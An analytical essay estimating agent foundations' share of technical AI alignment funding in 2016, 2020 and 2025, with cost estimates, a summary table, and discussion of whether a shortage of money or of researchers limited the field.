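CEA put technical spending at $4.66 million, of which $1.6 million was at AI companies. It seems to have counted $90,000 of MIRI's money twice, once in MIRI's budget and once as spending from a Future of Life Institute grant. CEA had warned that it might have missed some double counting. Removing the duplicate and replacing MIRI's budget with its actual spending gives a total of $2.95 million outside the companies. The total could be as high as $3.65 million, because CEA classed $0.7 million at the Future of Humanity Institute as strategy and some of that may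 have paid for technical research.

Company spending is harder to estimate. CEA talked to researchers about how much of their time they spent on safety and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000. It called the results very rough, so the range below runs from 50% to 150% of its figure.

### 2020

Between 20 and 40 per cent of MIRI's researchers worked on agent foundations in 2020, and the same share of its $7.7 million is $1.54 million to $3.08 million. For G, the low figure is $20,000, roughly what the Long-Term Future Fund would have given the subject that year at its usual strict share. The high figure is $360,000, enough to pay all three FTEs outside MIRI $120,000 each, but it may count some money twice because MIRI paid some of its associates.

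No estimate of technical spending exists for 2020, so it has to be calculated from total spending on AI risk. That total was probably between $40 million, the estimate from 80,000 Hours, and $50 million, the top of a range that the philosopher Toby Ord gave for 2020. In CEA's data, technical research made up 62 per cent of spending outside companies in 2016 and a forecast 51 per cent in 2017. Applying these percentages to the 2020 total gives $20 million to $31 million for technical research.

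The lower end of the range for total alignment funding looks too small, because MIRI alone would have accounted for 38 per cent of it with only about 22 per cent of the field's researchers. A larger total would make agent foundations' share smaller, so the true share is more likely to be in the lower half of its range.

Company spending in 2020 has to be interpolated between CEA's $1.6 million for 2016 and the $32 million for about 2023. Steady percentage growth gives $9 million, and equal yearly increases give $19 million.

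### 2025

MIRI no longer had an agent foundations team in 2025, so almost all the money was in G. SFF recommended $244,000 for AFFINE, and Dovetail spent about $44,000 of its first grant on fellows that year. These add up to the low figure of $0.29 million, which leaves out the money that paid CORAL's staff, MIRI's two remaining researchers and most of the people who worked alone. The high figure of $2.64 million assumes that all 22 people in the high version of the narrow count received $120,000 each.

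The low estimate of technical spending outside companies starts with Coefficient Giving's commitments, which averaged $188 million a year from 2023 to 2025. That average is a fair guide to yearly spending if a typical grant lasts three years. About half of it, $94 million, may have gone directly to research. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that most of the technical money in its data went to "investment", such as training and forecasting, instead of work that makes systems safer now.

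Six other funders gave about $145 million for AI safety. If half of that was for technical work, it adds $73 million and brings the low total to $167 million. The high total is $424 million, which assumes that all $351 million of Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 was technical spending in that year.

An estimate from headcount supports the low total. McAleese's list has 519 FTEs in technical safety outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At MIRI's 2019 cost of $316,000 each, they would have cost $164 million. The true cost may be higher, because many of them run experiments that need expensive computing.

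McAleese's 85 safety researchers at companies would cost about $45 million at $400,000 to $600,000 each. If the total should also include the 500 or more people Arb Research counted under iterative alignment, they would add about $300 million.

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | $1.2M–$1.5M | $1.6M–$3.4M | $0.3M–$2.6M |
| Technical alignment without companies | $3.0M–$3.7M | $20M–$31M | $167M–$424M |
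| **Share without companies** | **34–49%** | **5–17%** | **0.07–1.6%** |
| Technical alignment with companies | $3.8M–$6.1M | $29M–$50M | $212M–$769M |
| **Share with companies** | **20–39%** | **3–12%** | **0.04–1.2%** |

Each low share is the smallest estimate for agent foundations divided by the largest total, and each high share is the largest estimate divided by the smallest total, so the ranges are wider than a reasonable person's uncertainty. The share that excludes companies better reflects what donors chose, because company salaries distort the share that includes them. CEA pointed out that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much for the same work.

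SFF's 2025 round provides a check that doesn't depend on these totals. An outside analysis sorted the 89 organisations SFF recommended and estimated that $29.4 million of the $34.3 million went to AI, with a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million depending on how one treats organisations that also do other work. AFFINE's $244,000 was 0.8 to 0.9 per cent of the AI money, or about 1.7 per cent of the money for technical research if that was half of the AI money.

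This is slightly above the top of the range for the whole field. SFF may have favored agent foundations more than most funders did, and other agent foundations groups may also have received money in that round. AFFINE, however, spent part of its time on training. The check shows that agent foundations no longer received a share like that of 2020, at least from SFF.

### Why the share fell

Between 2016 and 2020, spending on agent foundations rose from about $1.3 million to $2.5 million, using the midpoints of the ranges. Much of that rise came from MIRI's higher cost per researcher, since the number of people working on the subject there hardly changed. Agent foundations' share of funding still fell, because technical spending outside companies grew nearly eightfold.

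The share fell after 2020 because funding for agent foundations shrank while technical spending outside companies grew from about $25 million to $295 million. The midpoints of the agent foundations estimates are less suitable here, because the high figures rest on unlikely assumptions. Better guesses are $2.1 million for 2020, based on five of MIRI's 20 researchers, and $1 million for 2025, which assumes that the known grants were less than a third of the money.

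On these figures, the share fell from about 8 per cent to 0.3 per cent, mostly because funding for the rest of the field grew. That growth alone would have cut the share by a factor of 12, to 0.7 per cent in 2025, even if agent foundations had kept its $2.1 million. If agent foundations had lost half its money while funding for the rest of the field stayed the same, the share would have been about 4 per cent.

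If the known grants were nearly all the money agent foundations received, its loss of funding would explain more of the fall in its share. With $0.29 million for agent foundations and the low estimate of the field's total, that loss and growth elsewhere in the field contributed about equally. If everyone in the central count had a full salary, growth elsewhere would explain nearly all of the fall.

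The share may not recover much in 2026, even with a new team at Resolution. If all 17 people in the narrow count cost as much as a MIRI researcher did in 2019, they would need $5.4 million a year. Nine large funders expect to give close to $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. If half of that goes to technical work, agent foundations would make up 0.6 per cent of the technical funding.

### Whether money or people limit the subject

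Agent foundations was poorly funded in 2025, even for its size. Its small share of alignment funding doesn't show this by itself, because a subject with few capable researchers can't absorb much money. But the known grants came to only about $21,000 per person in the narrow count, while the field outside the companies had somewhere between $320,000 and $820,000 per researcher. In 2020, agent foundations had roughly $260,000 per person.

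Events after MIRI closed its team also suggest that a lack of money limited the field. Demski went without pay, AFFINE raised little for MIRI's former researchers, and Kosoy's appeal brought in nothing. None of these researchers needed to be trained or persuaded to work on the subject.

Coefficient Giving, the main funder, could have afforded to pay all 14 people in the 2025 count. At $120,000 each, a year's pay would have been $1.7 million, or 0.5 per cent of what it committed that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. If it considered the researchers and did not fund them, it must have thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

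Funders had reasons to think so. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in 2016 that the research would help if transformative AI came soon, and by 2026 Coefficient Giving had a team planning for the possibility that it would arrive within a few years. Open Philanthropy also presented its 2025 call for proposals as a way for machine learning research to reduce the risk. MIRI's own leaders, who knew the team's work better than any funder, had given up on it, and a donor who heard that might reasonably have decided not to investigate further.

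It is also possible that no funder made a considered judgment. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in that area for a year or two. The 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, the equivalent of 250 grants of $120,000. Someone with that workload has little reason to spend 100 hours on one theoretical agenda, as Dewey did on MIRI's in 2016.

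The argument that a shortage of people limits the work rests partly on reports from funders. When Favaloro's colleagues looked for excellent technical proposals they had missed, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few were ready for funding. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Both remarks were about AI safety in general, and agent foundations may differ, since its researchers had projects and no funder. But MIRI had money in 2018 and still found suitable people hard to recruit, which is better evidence because it concerns agent foundations.

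Training could ease a shortage of people, but MATS accepted only about 60 of 460 applicants for its summer programme in 2023, even though the programme cost less than $1 million. Applicants and funds were both available, so the shortage was probably of people who could mentor newcomers or run such a programme. In agent foundations, the possible mentors are largely the same researchers who were looking for salaries, so a funder that doesn't pay one of them may also lose some of that person's future students.

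A lack of money, or funders' unwillingness to spend it on agent foundations, probably limited the dozen or so people already in the field between mid-2024 and 2026. With more funding, the number of available researchers would soon have become the limit. A donor who had offered $20 million a year in 2025 could not have found 160 more researchers like Demski at $120,000 each.

Funders' records of rejected applications would settle much of this. If experienced researchers applied, got good reviews and were turned down for lack of funds, the first explanation is right. If reviewers wrote that the work would come too late, the limit was funders' judgment. If hardly any qualified people applied, the limit was the supply of researchers. It isn't publicly known whether MIRI's former researchers applied to Open Philanthropy. The records might not be very informative, however. A critic who had run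 an AI policy group argued in 2025 that none of the five largest institutional funders scored most of their governance applications against written criteria. He sent the funders a draft, and none of their corrections changed that point.

Comparing the decisions of funders who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive would help show whether agent foundations proposals go unfunded because money is short or because funders doubt the work. If donors who expect advanced AI to take decades also decline these proposals, short timelines are not the main objection.

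Resolution's recruitment will also provide some evidence about whether the field is short of people or money, because the team, unusually for this field, has secure funding and wants to grow. If its posts stay empty for a year at good salaries, people are scarce. Filling them quickly would suggest a shortage of money, but only if the new staff had previously been unable to work on agent foundations full time. Hiring people from Dovetail or CORAL would fill the posts without adding anyone to the field.

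Coefficient Giving is also testing whether money can bring in new people. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Paying everyone in the 2025 narrow count for a year would have cost about a sixth as much. Mathematicians who come through the institute may prefer problems about trained networks, so the number who choose agent foundations will depend on the subject's appeal as well as its funding.
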